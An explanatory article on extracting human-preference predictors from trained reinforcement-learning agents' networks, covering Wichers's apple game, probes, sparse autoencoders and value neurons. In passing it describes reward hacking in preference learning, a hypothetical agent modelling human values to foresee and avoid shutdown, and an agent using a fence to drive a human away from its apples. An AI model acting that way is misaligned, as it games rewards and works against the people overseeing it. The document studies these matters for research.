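# Finding the part of a trained agent's network that predicts human preferences

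## What is being looked for, and why an agent might contain it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Whoever runs the training has to specify what earns reward, but nobody can write down everything that people care about. An agent that works among people may have to learn what they want in order to do its own job well, whatever that job is. If so, some part of its neural network may track whether the people nearby are satisfied, and researchers could find that part and use it as the reward for further training instead of specifying one by hand. Wichers (2020) set out this idea and ran a small test of it in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*.

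### A trained agent and its parts

A trained agent is a network that training has shaped to choose actions: a game-playing program, say, or a language model after reinforcement learning. Real ones are large, so take an invented one that picks apples in somebody's garden. It receives two inputs, the number of apples it has taken so far and a 1 if the owner is watching (0 if she is not). Two units, A and B, combine these inputs, and two scores follow from the units:

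$$A = \max(0,\ \text{apples} + 2 \times \text{watching} - 4) \qquad B = \max(0,\ 5 - \text{apples})$$

$$\text{score for picking} = B - A \qquad \text{score for waiting} = A$$

The agent takes the action with the higher score. The multipliers in these formulas, such as the 2 in front of "watching", are the weights. Training sets them, and they don't change afterwards. A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input, so it changes as the input does. With four apples taken and the owner watching, A's activation is 2 and B's is 1. Picking scores −1 and waiting scores 2, so the agent waits. When the owner turns her back, A's activation falls to 0 and the agent picks a fifth apple.

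Now suppose that the owner gets annoyed at the third apple if she is watching, and at the fifth if she is not. Unit A is above zero exactly when she is annoyed. Unit A and the weights leading into it form a subnetwork, which is a subset of a network's units or weights with the rest removed or set to zero. This subnetwork predicts the owner's annoyance, even though training rewarded the agent only for apples. In a network with millions of weights, nobody would know where to look for such a subnetwork.

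Four terms come up often in the search. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights or units to keep, so (1, 0) keeps A and drops B. Ablation means removing the contribution of chosen units or weights and measuring what changes. For example, with A set to zero, the agent picks the fifth apple while the owner watches. A probe is a small model trained to predict a label, such as "owner annoyed", from a network's activations. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

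### A predictor learned from comparisons

A human preference predictor is a function that takes a state or an output and estimates whether, or how much, it satisfies a human's preferences. Unit A is a crude example. More often, predictors are built separately from the agent, using people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took this approach with Atari games and simulated robots. The agent had no access to the true reward. Instead, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called a tie, or declined to compare them. A second network learned to score each moment so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise those scores, and its changing behaviour supplied new clips.

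The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. If the two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the network's scores total 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the probability that the person chooses clip 1 is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer because only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. The training penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if she chooses clip 1 and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if she chooses clip 2, in which case training moves the network's scores further to fit her choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip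 is plainly better. This lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and means that no prediction can go above 0.95.

The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

But people had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, the agent maximised that part, and its behaviour drifted into situations that the early clips did not cover. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences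 and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to the comparisons and still found reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers did not intend.

Wichers started from the problem that an agent can exploit errors in a predictor of human preferences. A predictor that generalised better from fewer labels should leave fewer errors to exploit, and the network of an agent already trained among people might contain parts that could be used to build one.

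### Why an agent might learn preferences anyway

The argument has three premises, some better supported than others: people affect the agent's reward, predicting people therefore helps the agent get more reward, and the network learns whatever helps the agent get more reward.

It is easy to design a game in which people affect the agent's reward, and they often affect it outside games too. Wichers gives the extreme case of an agent whose aims conflict with human values, which would still need to understand those values to foresee when people will shut it down. Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of human preferences*, go further and expect an agent with any real-world objective to need to understand human preferences, because humans live in the real world. That seems too broad, since modelling the staff's preferences would do little to help a program that regulates a pump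 in a sealed plant.

How useful it is for an agent to predict people depends on what it can do with the prediction. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in a cooking game. Their agents had a memory that carried over from step to step, and earned reward only for soup. Each agent worked with partners who were quick at one kitchen task and slow at another, and it could decide which task the partner did. Linear probes trained to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory did no better at the start of an episode than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They improved much less for agents that had met the same range of partners but could not assign the tasks. Because the probes predicted ability and the partners were programs, this is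 indirect evidence about human preferences. Still, the argument relies on the same pressure to model others. That pressure weakened when the agent could not direct its partner, but it did not disappear, since the probes still picked up some information about the partner.

An earlier experiment came closer to preferences by testing for what another agent was trying to do. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. A linear probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, where chance was 33%. The same kind of probe did worse on the agent's raw observations. The hidden layer is computed from those observations, so it cannot contain information they lack, but training had put the information in a form that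 a simple probe could read. Probes were also less accurate on the second hidden layer, which is closer to the choice of action, and no better than chance on the actions themselves. Under the standard training method, one agent went to the same landmark 99% of the time, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. The researchers shuffled the agents' order during training to remove these habits.

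There is also a mathematical result about what an agent must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that accept goals as instructions, including chains of up to $n$ sub-goals. Suppose that such an agent succeeds at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices alone are enough to reconstruct how the environment behaves. The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it goes for, which reveals which goal is more likely to succeed; enough of these choices pin down the underlying probabilities. If an action truly leads to some next state with probability $P$, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

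$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is $P = 0.5$, the agent is flawless and the chains have 51 sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.14. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from the behaviour of these agents.

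If a person's reactions belong to the environment, a capable enough agent must have learned something about them. But the theorem covers agents that can follow many different goals, whereas the proposal concerns an agent trained on one. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, and people's preferences are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to less general agents. Even a capable agent may not learn about rare events. Because the reconstruction works from behaviour, it gives no reason to think that the knowledge sits in one small part of the network. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

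The weak step in the argument is that it only covers preferences that affect the agent's reward. Suppose the owner of the garden hates to see her branches bent but never does anything about it. The apple-picking agent loses nothing by bending them, so no unit has to track how she feels. The same goes for anyone who is asleep, absent, powerless or too polite to object. Even where a preference affects reward, the agent only needs to predict the person's reaction, which may be a poor guide to how much they mind. To check whether the effect on reward matters, Wichers included an agent that lost nothing when the simulated human took its apples, and found that its activations predicted the human's state less well. An irrelevant preference might still be detectable in the network, perhaps because it overlaps with something useful, but the argument gives no reason to expect this.

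### Extract the predictor, retrain the agent, repeat

Wichers's proposed use of all this is a loop:

1. Train an agent on an imperfect reward, in an environment with people in it.
2. Collect a small set of states, label each by whether it satisfies the people's preferences, and use the labels to extract a predictor from the agent's network.
3. Make the predictor's output the new reward, train the agent further, and go back to step 2.

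An agent passes through far more states than anyone could label, but if its network already separates the satisfying states from the others, a few dozen labels might be enough to find the distinction. *proposal method of locating useful subnets in large models* extends this idea to large models. It suggests using reinforcement learning to train a second model to pick out a small subnetwork useful for a chosen task, such as modelling human values.

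Neither of the two projects above retrained the agent using an extracted predictor as the reward. Wichers left the retraining to future work, and Wichers, Volpato and colleagues stopped after largely negative results at the extraction step. Retraining would raise at least two problems. First, an extracted predictor reads the agent's activations, and further training changes them, so someone would have to keep a frozen copy of the old network to compute the reward. Second, the new reward would push the agent towards states where no one has compared the predictor with a real person's judgement, which is how the endless Pong rallies came about. Fresh labels in every round would help with the second problem, but would require some of the labelling effort that the idea was meant to save.

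Unstated preferences can also be inferred without a trained network. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that infers them from the state of a place, since people have usually arranged it to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In one example, a robot has to cross a room to a door, with a vase in the way. The owner has been walking around that room and the vase is still whole, so she probably took care not to break it. For each candidate description of what the owner wants, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the past courses of action that would have led to the room's current state, then chooses the candidate that makes that state most likely. In another test, a robot with no assigned task found two apples in a basket that had earlier been empty, inferred that apples belong in baskets, and started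 to harvest.

An agent has no need to learn the preference for an intact vase as a by-product, since the robot is not penalised for breaking it. Shah and colleagues can recover this preference whether or not the owner would ever penalise the robot, because their evidence is what she did. Their method misses other preferences. When the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken, and the algorithm knew where she had started, it put almost no weight on the vase and the robot walked straight through it. Nor could it infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there. The method also needs to know in advance how the environment works, and it needs a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases, to which preferences can attach. A trained agent has learned its own features, but nobody has labelled them, and someone still has to find out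 which of them, if any, track a preference.

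## Setting up a test with a known answer

Nobody can look up what a real person wants in every situation, so it is hard to check a predictor taken from an agent's network. A simulated human makes checking easier, because the researcher wrote the rules for its behaviour and can label any state. Wichers built a small game with a simulated human, which still provides the main positive evidence for the idea.

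### The apple game

The agent moves left and right along the bottom of a grid, where it can press buttons. One button gives it an apple, which earns reward. The top of the grid shows a simulated human and the apples the agent has collected. Once the agent has taken too many, the human becomes angry and starts taking them back, and the agent loses reward.

A second button turns on an electric fence. If the human tries to take an apple while the fence is on, the fence scares the human away and then switches off. But the agent loses reward at every step while the fence is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it loses 1 point per step and that an angry human would take apples worth 5 points. An agent that turns on the fence one step before the human reaches for an apple loses 1 point. An agent that turns it on ten steps early loses 10, more than the 5 it would lose without the fence. The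 agent does best by waiting until the human is about to get angry, so it helps if part of its network tracks how close the human is to that point.

The agent saw the game as an image, with horizontal stripes for the human, vertical stripes for the apples and a checkerboard for the background. Wichers randomised the colours and the positions of the buttons and apples to make the game more varied. Episodes ended after a random number of steps.

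Wichers labelled a state 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared it away, and 1 otherwise. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs) trained without these labels. A DQN takes in a state and outputs a Q value for each action, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action. The agent could move left, move right or press a button. Wichers trained DQNs with various settings, kept those that earned the most reward, and recorded the activations of their last hidden layer.

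Wichers trained each predictor on 50 labelled states and measured its AUC on another 500. Wichers did this ten times with the activations of each of the four best agents and averaged the results. Choosing the predictors' settings used another 100 labelled states each time, so the method needed more than 50 labels. The predictors that did not use the agent's activations also had these extra labels, which keeps the comparison fair.

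### What each comparison rules out

The table gives the AUC for each input. "Best single value" means using only the number in the input that best separated the labelled states. "Compressed" means Wichers first reduced the input to fewer numbers with a standard statistical method, fitted on about 20,000 unlabelled states. A dash marks a combination with no result.

| Input to the predictor | Neural network | Best single value | Compressed, then neural network | Compressed, then best single value |
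|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.80 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Q values | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Activations of the no-penalty agent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Image from the no-penalty game | 0.78 | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.60 | – | – | – |

The predictor trained on activations clearly beat the one trained on images, although the agent computes its activations from the same images. The agent has already learned to interpret the images, whereas the image predictor has to learn this from 50 examples. With enough labels, the image predictor should catch up. The advantage of using activations is therefore that it takes fewer labels, which is what the proposal needs.

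Wichers tested whether any compact summary of the image would have reduced the number of labels needed by training autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from the list. Someone could count the apples in the rebuilt images, but a predictor trained on the short list reached only 0.60, even with the best of four autoencoders. The list evidently held the apple count, but not in a form that a predictor could easily use with so few labels.

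Another possible explanation is that the predictor only detects how much reward the agent expects, since an angry human is bad for the agent. If so, the three Q values should work about as well as the whole layer, but they reached only 0.79. The label rule may account for some of the gap. It assigns 0 both when the human is angry and threatens the agent's apples, and when the human has just run from the fence and doesn't threaten them. A single estimate of future reward would tend to be low in the first state and high in the second.

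The no-penalty agent is the most informative comparison. It played the same game but lost nothing when the human took its apples. It still had to learn to see buttons and apples, so if the activations helped only because they contained good general-purpose visual features, this agent's activations should have helped as much as the ordinary agent's. Using activations instead of the image raised the score from 0.80 to 0.93 for the ordinary agent, but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for the no-penalty agent. The two image scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the two sets of states were about equally hard to label. Nearly all of the activations' advantage therefore seems to come from the penalty.

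One weakness of this comparison is that the label 0 probably means something slightly different in each agent's data. An agent with nothing to lose has no reason to pay for the fence, so it probably meets few humans who have run away from one. A new study could avoid this by recording one set of images and feeding it to both agents. Wichers also reports only averages, not how much the results varied between runs.

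The best single unit reached 0.88, better than the whole image. Wichers took this to mean that one neuron holds most of the information about the human's preferences. But picking the best of many units with few labels can produce a good score by luck, and the same procedure gave 0.73 on the no-penalty agent.

Wichers did not intervene on the agent, for example by setting the best unit to zero to see whether the agent would still use the fence at the right time. The results show that a predictor can recover the human's state from the activations, but not whether the agent's decisions depend on that information.

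### The preference must affect the agent's reward

The no-penalty result suggests designing new tests around a preference that the agent is penalized for ignoring. Two later studies with other targets support this.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared cooking agents that could assign tasks to their partners with agents that could not. They recorded the memory of each type of agent as it worked with 46 different partners in five kitchens. Agents that could not assign tasks held less information about their partners' speeds than agents that could assign tasks but had trained with only one partner. So having a use for the information mattered more in this game than having met a variety of partners.

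*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task given to both mice and pairs of artificial agents. Each agent had to walk to a spot on a grid and "poke" it. In one phase, an agent earned reward for its own pokes. In the other, both agents had to poke within a short time of each other to earn reward. When reward depended on the partner, the partner's position explained more of the variation in the agents' hidden activity, and more units tracked it. As in the no-penalty comparison, the main change was in what earned reward. The partner's position was a simpler target than a preference, because an agent could see where its partner was.

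Jiang and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention missing from the apple game. Some units were most active when both agents were close to their spots. Removing these units cut the number of pokes by 73%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

### Neither obvious nor out of reach

A commenter on the 2021 follow-up to Wichers's study pointed out that the preference also has to be of the right difficulty. If it is too easy, a predictor trained on the raw observations will learn it without needing the agent's network. If it is too hard, like judging how sublime a haiku is, the agent won't have learned it either. The useful preferences lie in a "goldilocks zone" in between. The commenter suspected that "too many apples" was on the easy side. One of the follow-up's researchers agreed that this was possible and said the team had chosen its preferences mostly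 by intuition.

A researcher can at least test whether a preference is too easy to predict, instead of relying on intuition. Before training any agent, they can train a predictor on the observations alone, using the planned number of labels. If it scores 0.98, the preference is too obvious. The apple game passes this check with a score of 0.80, but largely because there were only 50 labels, since the human's anger depends on a number of apples that anyone can count in the image.

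A harder version would give each simulated human a new limit in every episode, so that the same picture could show a contented human or an angry one. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied their partners' speeds in this way. The agent could learn a partner's speed only by working with it for a while, which required memory, and networks without memory earned less reward. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one of the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory moved to a state typical of work with the second kind of partner. A test of preferences could likewise change the human's limit halfway through an episode and check whether the predictor's output changes to match.

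The comparison with raw observations has to be fair. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a program trained to play Indian rummy, a card game in which players pick up and discard cards to form sets. A linear probe on 256 of its activations predicted which cards the opponent was holding, using 6,000 games against three scripted opponents. The card-counting baseline ruled out every card visible elsewhere and treated the rest as equally likely. The probe's AUC was 3.4 percentage points higher. When each method picked the 13 most likely cards, the probe correctly identified 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand.

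The baseline ignored the cards the opponent picks up from the open pile, which are also public. Someone who remembered those cards would also have beaten the baseline, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that public knowledge alone could not supply this information. A probe trained on the full history of visible moves would have been a better test of whether the program had worked out anything further.

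Average scores can also hide failures in the situations that matter most. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of driving programs to predict which of 64 squares in the view around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. As in the apple game, they compared the results with a probe on the raw input. The probes on activations did better overall, but for the program that had learned by imitating recorded drivers, the gains were much larger when the other vehicle drove straight than when it turned. Before near-collisions, the programs often failed to register the dangerous vehicle in time, even though they drove well by the usual measures. The apple game has a similar critical moment just before the human becomes angry. A predictor could score well on the many states where the human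 is plainly calm or plainly angry and still be useless at that moment, so a new study should report results for the states just before anger separately.

In the hardest cases, a poor result has two possible causes. The search may have missed the information, or the agent may never have learned it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, separates these causes by using tasks so simple that the right answer is known at every step. In one task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one digit at a time. The agent chooses about half of the digits, the others are random, and the agent earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even. Random play succeeds half the time. Perfect play succeeds 75% of the time, because an agent that knows whether the count so far is odd or even can guarantee success whenever it chooses the last digit.

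Allchin took three measurements. The first was the agent's success as a share of the best possible, which is 0.67 for random play (0.50 / 0.75). The second was the accuracy of a linear probe for odd or even on the agent's activations. The third was the accuracy of the same type of network when trained directly on the right answers, which tested whether it could do the task at all. That network was perfectly accurate, even on sequences four times longer than those it had trained on, so it could represent the count. However, the agent did not learn to do this from reward under a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It scored 0.66, and the probe was barely more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Five times as much training made no difference. A stronger algorithm raised the agent's score to about 0.80 and the probe's accuracy to 13 to 20 percentage points above that baseline.

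The structure of the task partly predicted this. Allchin looked at tasks in which no digit leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses track of the state stays lost. In 86 of 103 such tasks, the probe failed to recover the state to the required standard. A little visible evidence helped a lot. On a task involving remainders after division by five, the probe was 14 points better than guessing when the agent got no direct evidence of the state. This rose to 38 points when an extra signal revealed the state on one step in ten and was noise otherwise. For a simulated human, an occasional visible sign of annoyance might help in the same way. The networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and the work is by a single author, but the third measurement is easy enough to include in any such study.

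In *SkyNet* (2026), which uses a game with hidden cards, linear probes found no trace of the hidden cards' total in the ordinary agent's activations. They found some only in a version with extra outputs trained on their own targets, and even there the probe explained only 17% of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards. An agent can evidently learn to play without keeping hidden information in a form that a linear probe can read. If the researcher adds outputs to make the agent keep it in that form, the experiment no longer tests whether agents learn to do so by themselves.

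### Keeping the label apart from the agent's own reward

The preference has to affect the agent's reward, but if the human's anger always makes the agent lose apples, a unit that tracks the coming loss will look exactly like a unit that tracks the anger. The Q value comparison does not settle which one Wichers found. Q values combine everything that affects future reward, including the apples still to be collected, so a unit that tracks only this kind of loss could easily predict the preference better than they do. The no-penalty comparison does not settle it either, because without the penalty there is no loss to track.

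One remedy is to add another cause of the same loss. In the apple game, for example, storms could also carry off apples. The test set could then have 100 states with an angry human, 100 with a contented human and a storm on the way, and 100 with a contented human and clear weather. A unit that is active only when the human is angry would rank every angry state above every contented one, for an AUC of 1. A unit that is active before any loss of apples would rank angry states above clear-weather states but tie them with storm states. Ties count as half, so its AUC would be (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. Without storms, both units would score 1. The fence must also be useless against storms, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to distinguish a storm from an angry human.

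Labels can also depend on the agent's own plans. Matiisen and colleagues labelled each agent's goal as the landmark where it finished the episode, in a task that rewarded the agents for spreading out over the landmarks. If the agents always spread out, one heading for the first landmark could rule it out for the other two agents, so a probe that read only that agent's own plan would predict each of the others' landmarks correctly half the time. The agent's own landmark was in fact easier to predict than the others'. Accuracy at the lower end of the probes' 50–70% range may therefore depend little on any model of the other agents.

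It is safer to fix the goal before the episode begins and use it as the label. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* comes close to doing this.

This 2025 paper trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the behaviour of others on a grid as they pursued a series of subgoals. The training data did not include labels for the subgoals, but linear probes could read the current subgoal from the network's activations. The probes' accuracy depended on the layer and on how long the network had trained. It was lower for networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, so several stages of training are worth trying. Of these later studies, this one has the target closest to a preference. But the network was learning to predict behaviour and had no reward of its own at that stage, so the result does not show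 that an agent pursuing its own reward would learn other people's goals.

The last choice is how to divide the labelled states between training and testing. Neighbouring moments in an episode look alike, so if they are split between the two sets, a predictor can score well by recognising near-copies of moments it has already seen. Allchin and *IRumAI* both avoided this by keeping each episode or game entirely in one set. Mon-Williams and colleagues also divided their data by episode, but they put 16 episodes in the training set and 4 in the test set for every combination of partner speeds, so their probes were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of partner. If each simulated human has its own limit on apples, a stricter test would keep some of the limits out of the training set.

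## Searching among units

Once a researcher has recorded an agent's activations on the labelled states, they can search the units for a human preference predictor in several ways. These methods differ mainly in how many units they can combine and how many labels they need.

### Ranking units one at a time

The simplest search computes the AUC of each unit and picks the highest. Wichers used this method to find the unit with an AUC of 0.88 in the apple game. It requires no training, and anyone can inspect the chosen unit by looking at the states in which it is most active. A unit whose activation falls when the human is content is just as useful, since reversing its sign turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9.

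A closely related method ranks units by the difference between their average activations on two kinds of input. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* applied this method to opposing human values, using four dimensions based on a psychological questionnaire, the Schwartz Values Survey. This is closer to human preferences than most work on language models, but the study examined which values a model expresses in its text rather than whether people are satisfied with the text.

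The winning unit's score may be partly luck, as in the apple game. Suppose 25 of 50 labelled states satisfy the human. A unit unrelated to the human's preferences will have an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The best of 1,000 such units will score about 0.77 if they vary independently. The researcher therefore has to choose the unit on one set of states and score it on another.

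Ranking also fails if the network spreads the information over many units. For example, 100 units might each be 0.3 standard deviations more active when the human is content, with independent noise in each. Each unit alone would have an AUC of 0.58, but their sum would have an AUC of 0.98 because the differences add up faster than the noise. With 25 states of each kind, chance typically produces gaps of about 0.28 standard deviations, so none of these units would stand out in a ranking.

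Researchers disagree about how many neurons in real networks have one main job. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, published a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron may share its one job with fifty others, in which case the best single neuron will miss most of the information.

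### Sparse probes

A linear probe can combine units. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To keep the number of units small, the researcher can add an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight. For $n$ labelled states with activations $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ (1 if the human is satisfied, 0 if not), the loss is

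$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

The first part measures the prediction error and the second is the penalty. The penalty grows with the size of a weight at a constant rate, $\lambda$, so a unit gets a non-zero weight only if using it would reduce the error at a faster rate. A penalty on squared weights grows more slowly the closer a weight is to zero, so it tends to leave many small weights and no clear selection. All activations should be on the same scale before training. Otherwise a unit with small activations needs a larger weight to make the same contribution, and is penalized more for it.

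*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) limits the number of units directly by using k-sparse probes, which have at most $k$ non-zero weights. The method first keeps only the units whose average activations differ most between the two classes. If $k$ is small, an exact algorithm can then find the best set among them. For larger $k$, the researchers train a probe, keep the units with the largest weights, retrain on those alone, and repeat with a smaller $k$. They retrain because the best weights for 100 units are rarely the best weights for the 10 that remain.

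In the example with 100 weak units, a probe limited to 10 of them can reach an AUC of only about 0.75. Raising the limit improves the AUC, but then the probe no longer picks out a small part of the network. Plotting the AUC against $k$ helps, since a curve that keeps climbing suggests that the information is spread across many units.

Sparse probes have another problem when units duplicate each other. If two units rise and fall together, the probe can use either one, and chance variation in the data determines which gets the weight. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found something like this when it re-examined a claim that a few neurons in language models detect made-up answers. Across two models and three sets of questions, the selected neurons came from highly correlated clusters, and the selection was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data.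 One neuron in layer 16 persisted when they changed the dataset and the model. A sparse probe can evidently predict well even if many other units carry the same information as the ones it selects.

### Pruning a full probe

Another approach is to train one probe on all the units, with no L1 penalty, and then remove inputs one by one, starting with those with the smallest weights. If the AUC barely changes, the remaining units are enough. The probe can also have a hidden layer, which lets it use combinations of units that a linear probe cannot. For example, a human might be content when two units are both high or both low, but not when they differ.

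If the predictive information is spread over many units, the full probe can still use it, but pruning won't isolate a small set of units because the AUC falls steadily as inputs are removed. Pruning can also discard duplicate units that are useful. Ten identical units may share the weight that one unit would have had alone, so all ten can fall below the cut even if they carry the most useful information in the layer. The approach also needs many labelled states, because a probe with more inputs than labelled states can usually fit even random labels perfectly, and the order of its weights then means very little.

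### Describing the activations in new terms

Unlabelled states take almost no effort to collect, since the agent produces them whenever it runs. They let a researcher find a better description of the activations before using any labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. The predictor then receives only the activations' values along the first few directions.

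PCA works well on the 100 weak units. If half the states satisfy the human, the variance along the units' shared direction is 3.25 times the variance along any other, so PCA finds that direction first, without labels. This works only because nothing else in the example moves the units together. In a real agent, the position of a button may account for far more of the variation than the human's mood does, and PCA may then discard the information about mood.

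Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) suits activations that are never negative. The activations form a table $H$ with a row for each state and a column for each unit. NMF looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers, $A$ and $F$, whose product $AF$ is as close to $H$ as possible. Each row of $F$ is a pattern of units that tend to be active together, and each row of $A$ gives the amounts of these patterns in one state. Because the patterns cannot cancel each other, they are often easier to interpret than PCA's directions. NMF can find a preference spread over many units if those units form a pattern of their own. If the preference shares its units with something more prominent, NMF may merge the two.

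Neither project on simulated humans gives much reason to favour compression. In the apple game, compression left the AUC almost unchanged. *extraction of human preferences* also tried compression to get better features, as part of a largely unsuccessful search.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations with more numbers than there are units, but with most of those numbers at zero for any given input. Each number is the strength of a learned feature. The encoder computes the strengths $f$ from the activations $h$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

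$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the loss over a large set of recorded activations. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature strength. Each feature's column of decoder weights has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the feature strengths and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate.

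For example, suppose two units often have activations of 3 at the same time. Rebuilding these activations takes a total strength of 6 with a separate feature for each unit, but only 4.24 with one feature that points equally at both, so training favours the joint feature. The autoencoder can learn a feature that covers dozens of units this way. The researcher then uses the labels to rank features by AUC, as in the simplest search.

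Ranking a sparse autoencoder's features works for a predictor spread over many units, provided that the autoencoder has learned a feature for it. It may not have learned one if the preference comes up rarely or contributes little to the activations. It may also have split the preference among many features, in which case ranking features fails for the same reason as ranking units. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on reward models too, but a simple probe may be better when the goal is only to predict. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper by Heindrich and colleagues in which simple probes generalised better than sparse autoencoders to unfamiliar data.

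### A search for expected success in language models

The most developed recent search among units is by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, who trained a full probe and then pruned it. They looked for units that predict expected task success, meaning whether a language model will answer a question correctly, rather than human preference. A correct answer can still displease the person who asked, so the study is evidence about the method but not about preferences.

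When a language model writes an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the paper calls each number a neuron. The probe takes the hidden state of one layer, passes it through 1,024 hidden units and outputs one number, the estimated chance that the final answer will be correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Xu and colleagues trained the probe by temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one instead of comparing all of them with the final result. Write $V(s_t)$ for the estimate after $t$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and $r$ for the reward. The errors are

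$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) \ \text{ during the answer}, \qquad \delta_{T+1} = r - V(s_T) \ \text{ at the end}$$

and training reduces the sum of their squares. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99999, so it hardly matters. If the probe gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 over the course of a short answer that turns out to be right, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.14. If training compared every estimate with the final 1, the loss would be 0.65, and most of it would come from the early estimates, made when the outcome was still uncertain. Xu and colleagues chose temporal differences because a probe trained directly on the outcome can rely on fixed properties of the question instead of following the progress of the answer.

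To prune the probe, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute sizes of the 1,024 weights leading out of each input and removed the inputs with the smallest totals. They measured how well the probe's estimate, taken before the model began its answer, predicted whether the answer would be right. The AUC for this prediction stayed roughly level as they pruned. They conclude that fewer than 1% of the units, which they call value neurons, are enough, although the heaviest pruning listed in their settings left exactly 1%. The result held for maths, science questions, coding and instruction-following, and for models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families.

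A level curve is less impressive if the AUC was modest to begin with. In a comparison on four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it scored higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also used the best pruning level for each value-neuron score, which slightly inflates those scores. When measured after the model had finished its answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

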